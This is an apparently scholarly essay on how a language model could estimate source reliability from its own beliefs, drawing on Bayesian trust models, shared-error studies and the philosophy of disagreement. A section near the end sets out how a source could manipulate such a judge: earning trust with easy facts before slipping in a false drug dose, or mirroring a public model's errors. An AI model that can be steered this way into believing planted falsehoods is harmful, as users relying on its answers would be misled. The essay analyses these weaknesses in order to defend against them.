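Noor and Yang describe a more general mixture, in which the listener gives some weight to a source's stated accuracy and the rest to an alternative. Suppose a tool's manual says the tool is right 95% of the time, and we are 80% sure that this is true and otherwise expect random answers. If the tool reports something we thought was 5% likely, we should raise that probability to 24% and lower our confidence in the manual from 80% to 43%.

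### Simulations of trust updating

Hahn and colleagues tested Olsson's equations in an artificial world with a single true-or-false claim. A source reported on it ten times to two agents, which both started with a belief of 0.5. One agent revised both its belief and its trust after each report, with its trust starting from the Beta(2,1) distribution. The other kept its trust at 0.66. The simulations covered 21 levels of reliability and 21 base rates (how often the claim was true), with 1,000 runs for each combination. The score was the squared distance between the final belief and the truth.

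The equations help explain why updating trust gave no real advantage. An agent with a belief of 0.5 learns nothing about the source from the first report, but its belief rises to 0.67. When the source repeats the claim, the agent treats this as agreement with its own opinion and raises its trust to 0.70, although that opinion came entirely from the source. For the same reason, the agent doesn't learn to distrust a source that is always wrong. After ten false reports, an agent with fixed trust is about 99.9% sure of the falsehood, and updating trust doesn't help because the source has been consistent.

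Fixed trust also does well because beliefs converge on the truth with enough independent evidence, even if the agent misjudges the quality of that evidence, as *Knowledge through social networks* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2024) points out. The agent only has to be right about which way the evidence points. An agent that trusts every source at 0.66 will therefore reach the truth whether a source's reliability is 0.6 or 0.9, given enough reports. The exact level of trust matters much more when a source states a fact only once, as most websites do.

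Updating after every report also makes the result depend on the order of the reports. Suppose a source makes three reports for a claim and three against it. They should cancel out, and an agent with fixed trust does end with a belief of 0.5 in any order. With Olsson's equations, the belief ends at 0.56 if the three favourable reports come first and at 0.44 if they come last. When they come first, they raise the belief to 0.90 and trust to 0.75. The agent then treats the contrary reports as evidence that the source is unreliable and gives them less weight.

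The equations give the wrong result here because they store belief and trust as separate numbers. After the first report the two are linked, since the source is more likely to be reliable if the claim is true. One can avoid the error by keeping all the reports on a claim and, whenever a new one arrives, recalculating their joint probability for each possible reliability, starting from the original belief and trust. The order of the reports then doesn't affect the result.

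Early luck can have permanent effects. Von Sydow and colleagues followed groups of 50 agents for 50 steps, with a claim that was always true. When the agents shared their opinions, those who updated their trust were closer to the truth at first. But when the evidence was right 66% of the time, agents with fixed trust were later closer to the truth, because more of the updating groups had settled on a wrong or divided view. Agents in such groups can start to treat contrary reports as support for what they already believe.

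Hahn and colleagues found the same tendency to divide in their 2024 simulations. They called a population polarised if it contained at least one agent over 99.9% sure the claim was true and another over 99.9% sure it was false. Populations of isolated agents never polarised when trust was fixed, but some did when the agents updated their trust. Communication had an even larger effect, which grew with network size. Average accuracy was much the same whether or not the agents updated their trust.

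In a second set of the 2018 simulations, the agents with prior knowledge started with the true base rate as their belief, so their starting belief was 0.95 if 95% of such claims were true. When the base rate was close to 0 or 1, the agents' trust came close to the source's real reliability. Agents that updated their trust also did noticeably better than those with fixed trust when the source was usually wrong. But they did worse when the source was very reliable and the base rate was extreme, because their expectations were so strong that they almost ignored the reports. Merdes (2018) likewise concludes in *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision*, the published code for the simulations, that the strategy can beat a fixed guess only if the background knowledge is accurate enough.

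These simulations are a harsher test than this procedure would face. The agents usually began with no opinion and judged the source by its reports on one claim. A model with informative closed-book readings on a hundred claims is in a much better position, and the source can't influence those readings. On subjects the model knows nothing about, its readings will be near 0.5, so the discouraging results apply in full.

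### Whether people update their trust this way

In the experiments by Collins and colleagues on how a claim affects a speaker's rating, participants didn't know that the unexpected claims were false. Other participants had rated how convincing the claims were without a speaker, and the unexpected ones averaged 3.0 out of 10 in one group and 4.3 in another. Where a speaker's rating fell, it was because a claim was surprising, not because participants had caught an error.

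A further experiment tested for the same effect without mentioning reliability. Its 416 participants read about a speaker who made a claim to somebody else and later told them something neutral, such as that a new medicine can prevent heart attacks. Some participants saw an expected first claim, some saw an unexpected one, and some saw none. They rated the neutral claim 0.64 points higher on a 10-point scale after an expected claim than after an unexpected one. Compared with having no first claim, an unexpected claim lowered the rating by 0.56 and an expected claim raised it by 0.09. Most of the difference therefore seemed to come from the unexpected claims, though these comparisons were inconclusive. Overall, people seem to carry their judgment of a speaker over to the next claim, even when nobody asks them to judge the speaker.

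Collins and colleagues also tested whether people treat bad sources as random or as anti-reliable. The participants rated a claim, learned who had made it, and rated it again. When the speaker was reliable, such as a nurse giving medical advice, the rating rose by 1.84 points among 99 participants and by 2.23 among 79 others. When the speaker was unreliable, such as a drug addict giving the same advice, it fell by 0.72 and 1.73. A random source should have left the ratings unchanged, so the result favours Olsson's model over Bovens and Hartmann's. (Olsson was one of the researchers.)

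The rating may have fallen for a different reason. The participants first saw the claim with no speaker, and they may have assumed that it came from somebody ordinary and fairly well informed. Learning that it came from a drug addict would then remove that assumed support, and the rating would fall even if they considered the addict's word no evidence either way, rather than evidence against the claim. Whichever explanation is right, the simulations give little reason to think that what people do in these experiments makes their beliefs more accurate.

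### Choosing between the two calculations

The agreement formula is the better choice for rating a source from many past claims. It needs only a count of agreements and the model's measured accuracy, anyone can check the arithmetic, and its standard error shows when there isn't enough data. The error is usually too large for the estimate to be useful if there are fewer than about 50 claims, or if the model is right less than about 65% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If the model's confidence varies widely, one can apply the formula separately to high-confidence and low-confidence claims, using the accuracy measured for each group.

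Olsson's equations are more useful when claims arrive one by one and the model has to act before it has enough of them to rely on a count. They also make full use of both strong and weak beliefs. Following a few rules helps avoid the problems seen in the simulations.

1. Use the saved closed-book reading as p for every new claim, never a belief that the source has already changed.
2. Count each claim once, however often the source repeats it.
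3. If the source contradicts itself on a claim, calculate the joint probability of all its reports on that claim.
4. Rule out reliabilities below 0.5 unless there is independent evidence that the source tends to be wrong.

If each claim appears once and the claims are independent, their order no longer affects trust. Each claim multiplies the trust distribution by a factor that depends only on its saved reading, and the product is the same in any order.

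The two calculations then nearly agree. Suppose all 100 readings in the website example were 0.8 for the model's own answer, and the website agreed with 62 of those answers. Olsson's equation, starting from Beta(2,1), gives a trust distribution that peaks at 0.71, while the agreement formula gives 0.70. The difference comes from the initial trust, which would account for most of the estimate after only three or four claims. The initial trust should therefore be based on the record of similar sources where one exists.

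## How errors in the model's beliefs distort its trust

Anyone who judges sources by their own beliefs will misjudge some of them where those beliefs are wrong. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) points out that a misconception leads the judge to accept false claims that fit it and doubt true claims that don't. The effect on trust depends on the kind of error and on whether the source makes it too.

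In the website example, 62% agreement on yes-or-no questions and a model accuracy of 0.8 gave an estimated reliability of 0.70. If we had taken the model's accuracy to be 0.7, the estimate would have been 0.80, and with 0.9 it would have been 0.65. Rearranging the formula shows the pattern:

r − 0.5 = (A − 0.5)/(2a − 1)

Overrating the model's accuracy a moves every source's estimate r closer to 0.5, and underrating it moves every estimate further away. The order of the sources stays the same, so this mistake matters less to someone who only wants to pick the best of 20 websites.

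Errors that a source shares with the model can make it rank above a more reliable source. Suppose the model is right on 80% of questions, and a website is right on 70% and wrong wherever the model is wrong. Both are right on 70% of questions and both are wrong on 20%, so they agree on 90%. The formula then gives the website an impossible reliability of 1.17, which makes it look perfect. A second website that is right on 90% of questions, with errors independent of the model's, agrees with the model on only 74%, so it ranks lower.

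### How common shared errors are

Most shared errors are less complete than this. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often two readers accept the same false claim. If they accept shares p1 and p2 of all false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is:

p1p2 + ρ√(p1(1 − p1)p2(1 − p2))

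If one reader accepts 10% of false claims, another accepts 5%, and their errors are independent, 0.5% of false claims will be accepted by both. That share can rise as high as 5% if the first reader accepts every false claim that the second does.

If the errors of a model and a source have correlation ρ, their expected agreement rises by 2ρ√(a(1 − a)r(1 − r)). In one comparison, Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.28 between the errors of probes on different models. If the model's and the website's errors were this strongly correlated, the two would agree on 72% of questions instead of 62%, and the formula would put the website's reliability at 0.87 instead of 0.70.

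Other studies have found that models' errors overlap even more. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine model judges carried as much information as about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, there would have been fewer than one such case. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

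*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, so greater accuracy didn't make their errors more independent. One pair of models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

All these figures compare models with each other, so they apply most directly when the source is another model or a website written by one. They don't show how often a model shares the errors of a website written by people. Some overlap is likely, because models learn from such websites, but how much may vary widely by subject.

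Reading a judge's activations instead of its text output does not eliminate the errors it shares with other models. Gorbett and colleagues compared probes with text outputs on 15 open models, after adjusting the outputs to accept claims as often as the probes did. Pairs of models both accepted 13.3% of false claims when measured by their text outputs, and 9.1% when measured by probes. The probes did better because each was more accurate, not because their errors were more independent.

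Choosing a judge from a different model family also helped little. For one type of probe, it lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. For another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Measuring shared errors on questions with known answers is therefore safer than assuming that models from two developers will make different mistakes.

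Without known answers, one can prove only some of the errors that two readers share. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A reader that accepts both must be wrong about one, so if two readers both accept both, they share an error. Suppose two readers accept the same false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in six of those pairs they also both accept the true one. The check finds these six. In the other four, the readers consistently give the wrong answer, which looks the same as agreeing on the right one. Gorbett and colleagues prove that the answers alone cannot establish any further shared errors. The check also needs a source that will respond to both versions of a claim, which another model would do but a website usually wouldn't.

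If there is time to verify only a few claims, it makes sense to start with those that the model and the source agree on but the model is unsure about. Gorbett and colleagues took claims that two probes both accepted and ranked them by how close the less certain probe's output was to 0.5. Among the 10% closest, 23% were shared errors, compared with 10% in a random selection. Ranking by the more accurate probe's confidence alone worked slightly better, so the judging model's readings may be enough. This method helps find errors, but estimating how common they are still requires a random sample.

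### How a small bias becomes a large difference in trust

Even a weak tendency to make the same errors can have a large effect if the judge knows little. The economics paper *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2025) studies people who judge news sources by comparing the sources' reports with their own reasoning. These people know their reasoning is imprecise but are certain it is unbiased.

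In the model, each period brings a new issue, such as how well masks prevent the spread of a disease. A person reasons about it and reads a source's report, but never learns the true answer. A source's accuracy is the correlation between its reports and the truth. An accuracy of 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, but 0.6 doesn't mean the source is right 60% of the time. A source's bias is the correlation between its reports and one political side's position. In the main case, that position is unrelated to the truth. The accuracy and bias of the person's own reasoning are defined the same way.

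After many issues, the person knows how strongly their reasoning correlates with the source's reports. That correlation has two parts:

observed correlation = own accuracy × source's accuracy + own bias × source's bias

The person assumes that the second part is zero and divides the observed correlation by their own accuracy. Their long-run trust in the source is therefore:

trust = source's accuracy + (own bias × source's bias)/own accuracy

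Suppose a person has a small bias of 0.1. One source has an accuracy of 0.2 and a bias of 0.8 in the same direction. Another has an accuracy of 0.6 and no bias.

| Person's own accuracy | Trust in the biased source | Trust in the unbiased source |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

When the person's accuracy is 0.15, even a perfect source would have a correlation of only 0.15 with their reasoning. The biased source's correlation of 0.11 is high relative to that maximum, and it exceeds the unbiased source's 0.09. When the person's accuracy is 0.8, the unbiased source has a correlation of 0.48, twice the biased source's 0.24. If a source had the same low accuracy as the biased source but the opposite bias, the person with accuracy 0.15 would give it a trust of −0.33 and conclude that its reports tend to be the opposite of the truth.

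If people can also see which position each political side takes, they misjudge the sources' biases too. The person with an accuracy of 0.15 notices that their conclusions tend to favour one side and infers that this side is usually right, so an unbiased source looks slanted against that side. In the example, this person would estimate the unbiased source's bias at −0.54 and the biased source's at only 0.42, and so would think the unbiased source was the more biased of the two.

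The agreement formula has the same structure. On yes-or-no questions where "yes" and "no" are equally often right, and errors are equally common on both, an accuracy of a corresponds to a correlation of 2a − 1. An accuracy of 57.5% corresponds to a correlation of 0.15, and 90% to 0.8. The formula can then be written as 2r − 1 = (2A − 1)/(2a − 1), which is the observed correlation divided by the model's own accuracy, expressed as a correlation. The distortion is therefore most serious for models that barely do better than chance, whose estimates also have the largest sampling error. A larger sample reduces the sampling error but not the distortion.

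### Overconfidence, more sources and no trusted starting point

Gentzkow and colleagues also consider people who are unsure how accurate their own reasoning is. Biased people can become overconfident, because their reasoning matches the reports and one side's positions more closely than unbiased reasoning of the same accuracy could. They have ruled out bias, so they can only conclude that they are more accurate than they thought. Someone with an accuracy of 0.15 and a bias of 0.1 who reads a perfectly accurate source would come to estimate their own accuracy as at least √(0.15² + 0.1²), or about 0.18. So an accurate source can increase overconfidence. In this model, unbiased people never become overconfident.

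Reading more sources can reduce or increase disagreement, depending on how accurate the readers are. Suppose two people have biases of 0.1 and −0.1, and three sources have biases of 0.8, 0 and −0.8, with accuracies of 0.6, 1 and 0.6. If both people have an accuracy of 0.3 and each reads only the source they trust most, they both choose the unbiased one and end up with the same beliefs. If they read all three, each combines the reports in the way that best fits their own reasoning, and their disagreement rises from 0 to 0.1, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. If their accuracy is 0.15 instead, each would choose a biased source when limited to one, and reading all three lowers their disagreement from 0.57 to 0.31.

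A person with no trusted starting point can't learn which sources are reliable. When several sources agree, comparing them can't show whether they are all right or all wrong. Gentzkow and colleagues show that such a person can never rule out that a given source is perfectly accurate, uninformative or always misleading. An undetected bias in the starting point would have the same effect whether that starting point is the person's own reasoning or another source they trust. The paper's main results still hold if the person assumes a small fixed bias in their own reasoning.

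### What carries over to language models

The arithmetic applies to any judge, including a language model, that compares sources with its own answers and attributes all agreement to the truth. Unlike the people in the economists' model, a language model can be checked for bias using a set of questions with known answers.

Overall accuracy and calibration may not reveal errors that favour one side. A model could judge 80% of product claims correctly, with nearly all its errors favouring the manufacturer. One should therefore compare its accuracy on claims that favour each side of a dispute. If it accepts 90% of false claims that favour one side and only 10% of those that favour the other, a source that favours the first side will look too reliable. Using separate error rates for the two kinds of claim reduces the distortion, provided those rates also hold for the questions the source covers.

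Other assumptions remain untested for language models. In the economists' model, a person's bias follows the same political division on every issue. A language model's errors might follow a single division like this across subjects, or they might be mostly unrelated misconceptions. It isn't known whether a language model that judges sources without instructions treats its own beliefs as unbiased. The economists also assume that the person's reasoning doesn't depend on what the source says, but a source in the training data could have shaped the language model's beliefs.

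The long-run formula also applies only after many reports from the same source. In simulations by Gentzkow and colleagues, trust moved towards the predicted values more slowly when people's own accuracy was lower. A deployed model may never reach those values, because it usually starts each conversation without a record of earlier sources. The risk of reaching them is greater in a system that stores ratings and keeps updating them.

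### How judges come to trust different sources

Even without biased reasoning, two judges can also end up with opposite beliefs because they start with different levels of trust in their sources. Suppose, in Bovens and Hartmann's model, that one source says a claim is true and another says it is false. Alice gives the first source an 80% chance of being reliable and the second a 20% chance, while Bob does the reverse. Both start with a 0.5 probability that the claim is true, and unreliable sources toss a coin to decide what to report. Alice multiplies her odds by 9 for the first report and divides them by 1.5 for the second, so her probability rises to 0.86, while Bob's falls to 0.14.

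If Alice and Bob had started with the same trust in each source but different beliefs about the claim, the reports would have moved both beliefs in the same direction. This kind of polarization therefore occurs only when people start with different levels of trust in the sources. Two language models with identical knowledge could differ in this way if they were given different instructions about which websites are credible.

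Judges may also distrust anyone who disagrees with them. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, simulate agents who try to find out which of two treatments works better. The agents run their own trials and honestly share the results, but each doubts results from agents with different beliefs. If d is the distance between two agents' beliefs and P is how likely the result seemed beforehand, the listener's belief that the result really occurred is:

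1 − d × m × (1 − P), or 0 if this is negative

The number m sets the strength of the mistrust. Suppose m = 2 and the listener thought a result was 75% likely before the source reported it. If the listener's belief differs from the source's by d = 0.2, the listener becomes 90% sure that the result occurred. If it differs by 0.8, the listener becomes only 60% sure, which is less than before the report, and so moves away from what the evidence supports. This happens whenever d × m is greater than 1.

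Without mistrust, these groups always reached a consensus, though it was sometimes wrong. As mistrust grew, more groups split permanently and fewer agents reached true beliefs. Agents who still believed in the worse treatment ignored exactly those colleagues whose results could have corrected them. When the agents judged each other on two unrelated topics at once, their beliefs on the two became correlated, so disagreement about one treatment reduced trust in evidence about the other. A single trust rating that covers all subjects could have the same effect in a system of models. (Very mild mistrust slightly increased the share of true beliefs, probably because it stopped agents from settling too early.)

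Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, provide direct evidence that agreement raises a language model's trust. They asked a model for its opinion on an uncontroversial theme and showed it a history of someone's earlier statements. They then added a new statement that strongly agreed or disagreed with the model's opinion. Before and after adding it, they asked the model how likely that person's judgment was to be sound. Across 712 measurements, the changes in trust had a correlation of 0.85 with those predicted by a learning rule in which agreement raises trust and disagreement lowers it, and 86% were in the predicted direction. Under this rule, a listener who receives a surprising message changes either their opinion or their trust, whichever is less certain.

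Caticha and colleagues then simulated populations of 100 agents that used this rule. The agents usually split into two camps, trusting members of their own camp and distrusting the others, even without built-in group bias. Chance differences at the start determined which agents joined which camp. These agents were simple learning programs, so the simulations don't show that groups of language models would divide in the same way.

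Experiments with actual language models have had mixed results. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) describes earlier studies in which networks of model agents formed echo chambers and polarized. It also describes one in which debating agents moved towards agreement because they accepted claims more readily than they rejected them. Agreement is no safer than polarization if the group converges on an error that its members already share.

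### How a source could exploit the procedure

A source that knows how the judge works can earn trust with easy claims, then use that trust to get one false claim believed. Suppose a website publishes 20 well-known medical facts, each of which the model already gives a probability of 0.95, and then a false maximum dose, which the model gives 0.05. With Olsson's equations and a Beta(2,1) distribution as the initial trust, the website's rating changes as follows.

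| Stage | Mean trust |
|---|---|
| Start | 0.667 |
| After 20 easy true claims | 0.954 |
| After the false claim | 0.935 |
| After nine more easy true claims | 0.956 |

The false claim raises the model's belief in the wrong dose from 0.05 to 0.52. If that belief had started at 0.2, it would have risen to 0.84. The lie lowers the model's trust in the website very little, and nine more easy facts restore it.

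The calculation goes wrong because it treats success on easy claims as evidence of reliability on hard ones. A separate rating for doses would help. If the website's rating for doses were still 0.667, the false claim would have raised the model's belief only to about 0.10. Another solution is to give less credit for claims that an unreliable source would probably make anyway. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, 20 easy claims raise the probability that a source is reliable from 1/3 to almost 1 if an unreliable source would make each claim half the time, but only to 0.60 if an unreliable source would make each claim 90% of the time.

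A source could also copy the model's beliefs, since anyone can ask a publicly available model the same questions. Suppose the model is right on 80 of 100 questions. A source that knows the right answers repeats all 20 of the model's mistakes and 60 of its right answers, and lies on the other 20. It agrees with the model 80% of the time, so the agreement formula gives it an accuracy of 100%, although it is right on only 60 questions. The estimate looks plausible because it doesn't exceed 100%.

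Competition for trust can reward a milder version of this. In an extension of their model, Gentzkow and colleagues let news outlets choose their own bias. A single outlet chose to be perfectly accurate, but when many competed, some adopted the bias that earned the most trust from one side's audience. For readers with an accuracy of 0.15 and a bias of 0.1, the most trusted outlet has an accuracy of 0.83 and a bias of 0.55. They would trust it completely but give a perfectly accurate outlet a trust of only 0.83. Websites that rely on language models to send them visitors would have a similar incentive to fit the models' biases.

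Some current models would be vulnerable to a source with a good record. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) gives models wrong answers from a source and varies the source's stated accuracy. When the stated accuracy rose from 20% to 90%, the rate at which Gemma adopted the wrong answer rose from 1.3% to 58.6%, and Claude's rose from 2.6% to 20.3%. The change made little difference to GPT (from 7.4% to 9.6%) or Qwen (from 27.3% to 25.9%). Following a source that is usually right can be reasonable, so these results don't prove that the models trusted it too much, but they do show how much a good record can increase a source's influence when it makes a false claim.

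A source may not need an accurate record to gain a model's trust. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested six models with a source that disagreed with three others. Adding impossible statistics to the description of its methods increased the source's influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones did. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that repeating information could also reverse which source a model preferred, and that instructions in the prompt didn't fully prevent this. Counting each claim once offers some protection, but only if the software recognises copies on different websites.

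Separate ratings and limited credit for easy claims make these strategies harder for a source to carry out. They can't stop a source that knows which false beliefs the model holds, because repeating those beliefs earns trust even on hard questions. The best way to detect such a source is to check a random sample of its claims, including those the model agrees with.

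## Whether a disputed belief may count against the source that disputes it

The trust calculations above let a judge lower its trust in a source for contradicting one of the judge's own beliefs, even if that belief is wrong. Philosophers discuss whether this is justified in their work on disagreement, which is mostly about *peers*, people who have the same evidence and are about equally likely to assess it correctly.

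### The Independence principle

Two friends split a restaurant bill of $71.20 plus a 20% tip. Each works out the share mentally and rounds it up to the nearest dollar. He gets $43 and she gets $45, and in the past they have been right equally often. Christensen (2011) argues in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* that he can't dismiss her answer by reasoning that the share is $43 and so she must be wrong this time. That reasoning assumes the point in dispute, and a non-expert could use it to dismiss any number of experts.

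Christensen's *Independence* principle is meant to prevent this. When you are deciding whether someone's view of a claim should change yours, you should judge how far to trust their view without relying on the reasoning that led to your own. In the restaurant case, that leaves only the friends' equal records, so he should think $45 about as likely as $43. Philosophers call this kind of view *conciliationism*.

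The principle still lets him use facts about how he reasoned. Suppose he had done the sum several times on paper and with a calculator, and she appeared to have done the same. Most people would then stick with $43. Christensen thinks they would be right, because two people who check so carefully almost never disagree. When they do, one of them is probably joking or not paying attention, and he can rule this out for himself but not for her. This argument doesn't rely on his answer of $43, and he could have made it before seeing the bill.

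### Becoming the better judge by counting disagreements

In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) defends a similar position, the *equal weight view*, by asking what would happen without it. Two friends who think they are equally good at judging horse races watch a long series of close finishes, and nobody tells them the results. Suppose one of them is 70% confident of being right whenever they disagree. If the cases are independent, then after 20 disagreements that friend should be about 95% sure of having been right in most of them, and after 100, more than 99.99% sure. The friend would have become convinced of being the better judge without learning the result of any race. Elga considers this absurd, regardless of who was right more often.

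Elga holds that when you disagree with someone, your confidence that you are right should match the confidence you would have had before thinking about the question, given the circumstances of the disagreement. Suppose your friend can't think straight in the heat, so you expect to be right in 80% of the disagreements you have in hot weather. When one arises, you should be 80% confident that you are right.

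Disagreements can still sometimes count against a source. Christensen imagines that 99% of almanacs are 98% accurate and the other 1% are 1% accurate. You know that yours is one of the good ones because you bought it from a reliable publisher. A stranger's almanac then contradicts it on one fact after another. If the facts are yes-or-no and the errors are independent, the probabilities are as follows.

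| Contradictions in a row | Chance that the stranger's almanac is a bad one | Confidence in your almanac's first answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 98% |
| 1 | 20% | 60% |
| 2 | 86% | 93% |
| 3 | 99% | 99.7% |

A single contradiction should lower your confidence a lot, but several in a row should restore it, because you also have evidence about the publisher that doesn't depend on any of the disputed facts. Without that evidence, you could tell from the contradictions that one of the almanacs was probably bad, but not which one.

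A language model's disagreements with a website are evidence about the website's reliability if someone has measured the model's accuracy, for example at 80% on a set of questions with known answers. The model's confidence in its answers is not enough, because it doesn't establish how often those answers are correct.

### The fuel gauge

Elga compares this mistake to a better-known one called *bootstrapping*. In Jonathan Vogel's example, Roxanne has no evidence that her car's fuel gauge works and no other way to tell how much fuel she has. On the first day the gauge reads "full". She concludes that the tank is full, and therefore that the gauge was right. After ten days of this, she credits the gauge with a perfect record and decides that it is reliable.

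Roxanne's reasoning clearly goes wrong, but it is harder to see at which step. Some philosophers think that she may believe each reading but may not use those beliefs to conclude that the gauge is reliable. Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, argues that this position is hard to maintain. If Roxanne is entitled to believe that the tank is full and that the gauge reads "full", she can hardly refuse to believe that the gauge was right. And if it was right ten times, she can hardly doubt that it works, since a gauge that picked one of five readings at random would do that about once in ten million attempts. Barnett concludes that Roxanne's mistake was to believe the readings of an unverified gauge at all. Using them to check the gauge is a special case of that mistake.

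Barnett proposes replacing full belief in a source's answer with a confidence equal to the source's *expected reliability*, the average of its possible reliabilities weighted by their probabilities. If a source is equally likely to be perfect or to be guessing on yes-or-no questions, its expected reliability is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The rule applies when there is no other evidence about the claim and the source is equally credible whichever answer it gives. Someone who held each of a long series of answers at 0.9 would in effect have gone from 50% to 80% sure that the source was perfect without any check, because 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

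The simulated agents that trusted a source more each time it repeated itself made Roxanne's mistake, because they were checking the source against an opinion they had got from it. A language model can make the same mistake about itself. If it grades every source against its own answers and counts each disagreement as the source's error, the model will look like the most reliable source.

### The case for using the disputed reasoning

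Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2010), objects that the equal weight view ignores the evidence. Suppose two peers study the same evidence, which supports a probability of 0.2 for some hypothesis. One gives it 0.2 and the other 0.8. The equal weight view requires both to move to 0.5, regardless of what the evidence supports. The result is stranger if the evidence supports 0.3 and both misread it, arriving at 0.7 and 0.9. They then settle on 0.8, and the view implies that this belief is reasonable even though neither had any good grounds for it.

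Christensen replies that a person can respond correctly to a disagreement and still have an unreasonable belief, because they misjudged the original evidence and have not corrected the mistake. This seems a good answer to the second case. It does not settle how much weight a person who read the evidence correctly should give it.

Kelly thinks that person should still give the disagreement some weight. A mathematician who has found a valid proof should become less confident if one colleague after another says it is unsound. But the proof is still very strong evidence, and on Kelly's view it counts along with the colleagues' opinions. Kelly can therefore reply to Elga that nobody has to be 70% confident in every disagreement, because the right confidence depends on how good the evidence is in each case. You may reasonably stop regarding a fellow student as a peer if, over a semester, the student's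 arguments keep seeming weak to you and really are weak.

As Kelly admits, it can be very hard for you to tell whether the arguments are weak or you are too dogmatic to appreciate them. This makes the view difficult to use as a procedure. A language model with a false belief would apply it just as confidently as one with a true belief. But Kelly is right that the evidence shouldn't be ignored. If a website shows its dose calculation, the model can check the steps and may find an error that comparing the two answers would not reveal.

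Lord (2013), in *From Independence to Conciliationism*, argues against Independence itself. In his example, you have moved into a house where mail still arrives for a former tenant, Adams. A postal worker who sorts the mail reasonably believes that Adams lives there. You know that only you and your roommate do, and surely you may discount the postal worker's belief for that reason. Under Independence you may not, because that knowledge is the reason you held your own view. You could still point out that you have more evidence than she does, but Lord finds it bizarre that you could mention having this evidence and not say what it is.

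Lord offers a counterexample to a version of the principle limited to people with the same evidence. A professor and a student have both read a passage but disagree about what it concludes, and surely the professor may point to the sentence that settles the matter. Limiting the principle to full peers avoids any uncontroversial counterexample, but then it can't explain what is wrong with a student who dismisses the professor by assuming that the professor is mistaken. Such dogmatism was the reason for having the principle. Lord claims to have refuted only the attempt to derive conciliationism from Independence, not conciliationism itself.

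Trick questions raise a different problem. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Someone who almost answered that the ball costs 10 cents, and then saw that it costs 5, has good reason to think that a friend who says 10 cents fell for the trick. But 10 cents is a trap only if it is wrong, so this explanation relies on the disputed reasoning. Without assuming that 10 cents is wrong, they may still have some reason to trust the friend's answer less, since a person who has considered both answers is probably more reliable than one who stopped at the first.

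Moon's *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) presents further counterexamples but revises the principle instead of rejecting it. In one case, a reliable friend tells Boris that Peggy is at a party, and that if Peggy is there, Quinn can't be trusted about where she is. Quinn then says that Peggy isn't there. Boris seems entitled to ignore Quinn, but only by relying on the claim Quinn disputes, that Peggy is at the party.

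Christensen, in *Formulating Independence* (2019), answers that Boris doesn't need that claim. It is enough that a reliable source made it and warned him about Quinn, and that he knows nothing else about Quinn. But Christensen goes through several versions of the principle and admits he has no "clear, clean, and precise" way to deal with every difficulty. One difficulty is that the same fact can bear on both the answer to a question and a person's reliability in answering it. If your friend is bad at sums containing sevens, the figures on the bill help determine the total and also how far to trust her answer.

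It is also unclear how much to set aside. In the 2011 paper, Christensen tentatively suggests leaving out only the steps in dispute, so if both friends agree on $42.72 before rounding, one can use that figure against the other's answer of $45. But a stranger in a foil hat may dispute nearly everything you believe, which leaves almost nothing to judge him by. Christensen's solution is to move towards someone's view only as far as you have good independent reason to think them reliable, and you have almost no such reason with the stranger.

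### Leaving the disputed claim out of the estimate

These objections make it doubtful that Independence holds without exceptions, but a judge with no answer key can still use it as a working rule.

1. Set aside the disputed claim and any others that stand or fall with it.
2. Estimate the source's reliability from its remaining claims on the same kind of question.
3. Combine that estimate with the model's calibrated closed-book reading of the disputed claim.
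4. Add the disputed claim to the source's record only afterwards, for use in judging its other claims.

The third step uses the model's belief as an instrument reading. Christensen's 2019 paper has a similar idea. In its example, Alicia is 99% confident of her answer to a logic puzzle, then learns that she has taken a drug that makes such confident answers wrong 30% of the time. Her confidence should fall to about 70%, even if her reasoning was perfect. A reliability table corrects a model's confidence in the same way.

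The order of the steps prevents the model from counting its belief twice. In the earlier flat-Earth example, the listener's belief rose from 0.05 to 0.095 because they calculated it from their original trust in the speaker. If they had lowered their trust first and used the lower figure, their belief would have risen only to 0.055.

Related claims can distort the reliability estimate more. Suppose a medical website makes 60 yes-or-no claims and the model is right 80% of the time. Ten of the claims follow from one dosing rule that the model considers wrong, so it disagrees with all ten. It agrees with 34 of the other 50. The agreement formula gives the website a reliability of 0.61 using all 60 claims and 0.80 without the ten. The first estimate is lower because it counts the disagreement about the rule ten times. If the model's reading for the rule is 0.2, its belief should rise to 0.28 with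 the first estimate and 0.50 with the second, which gives the model and the website equal weight because they are then equally reliable.

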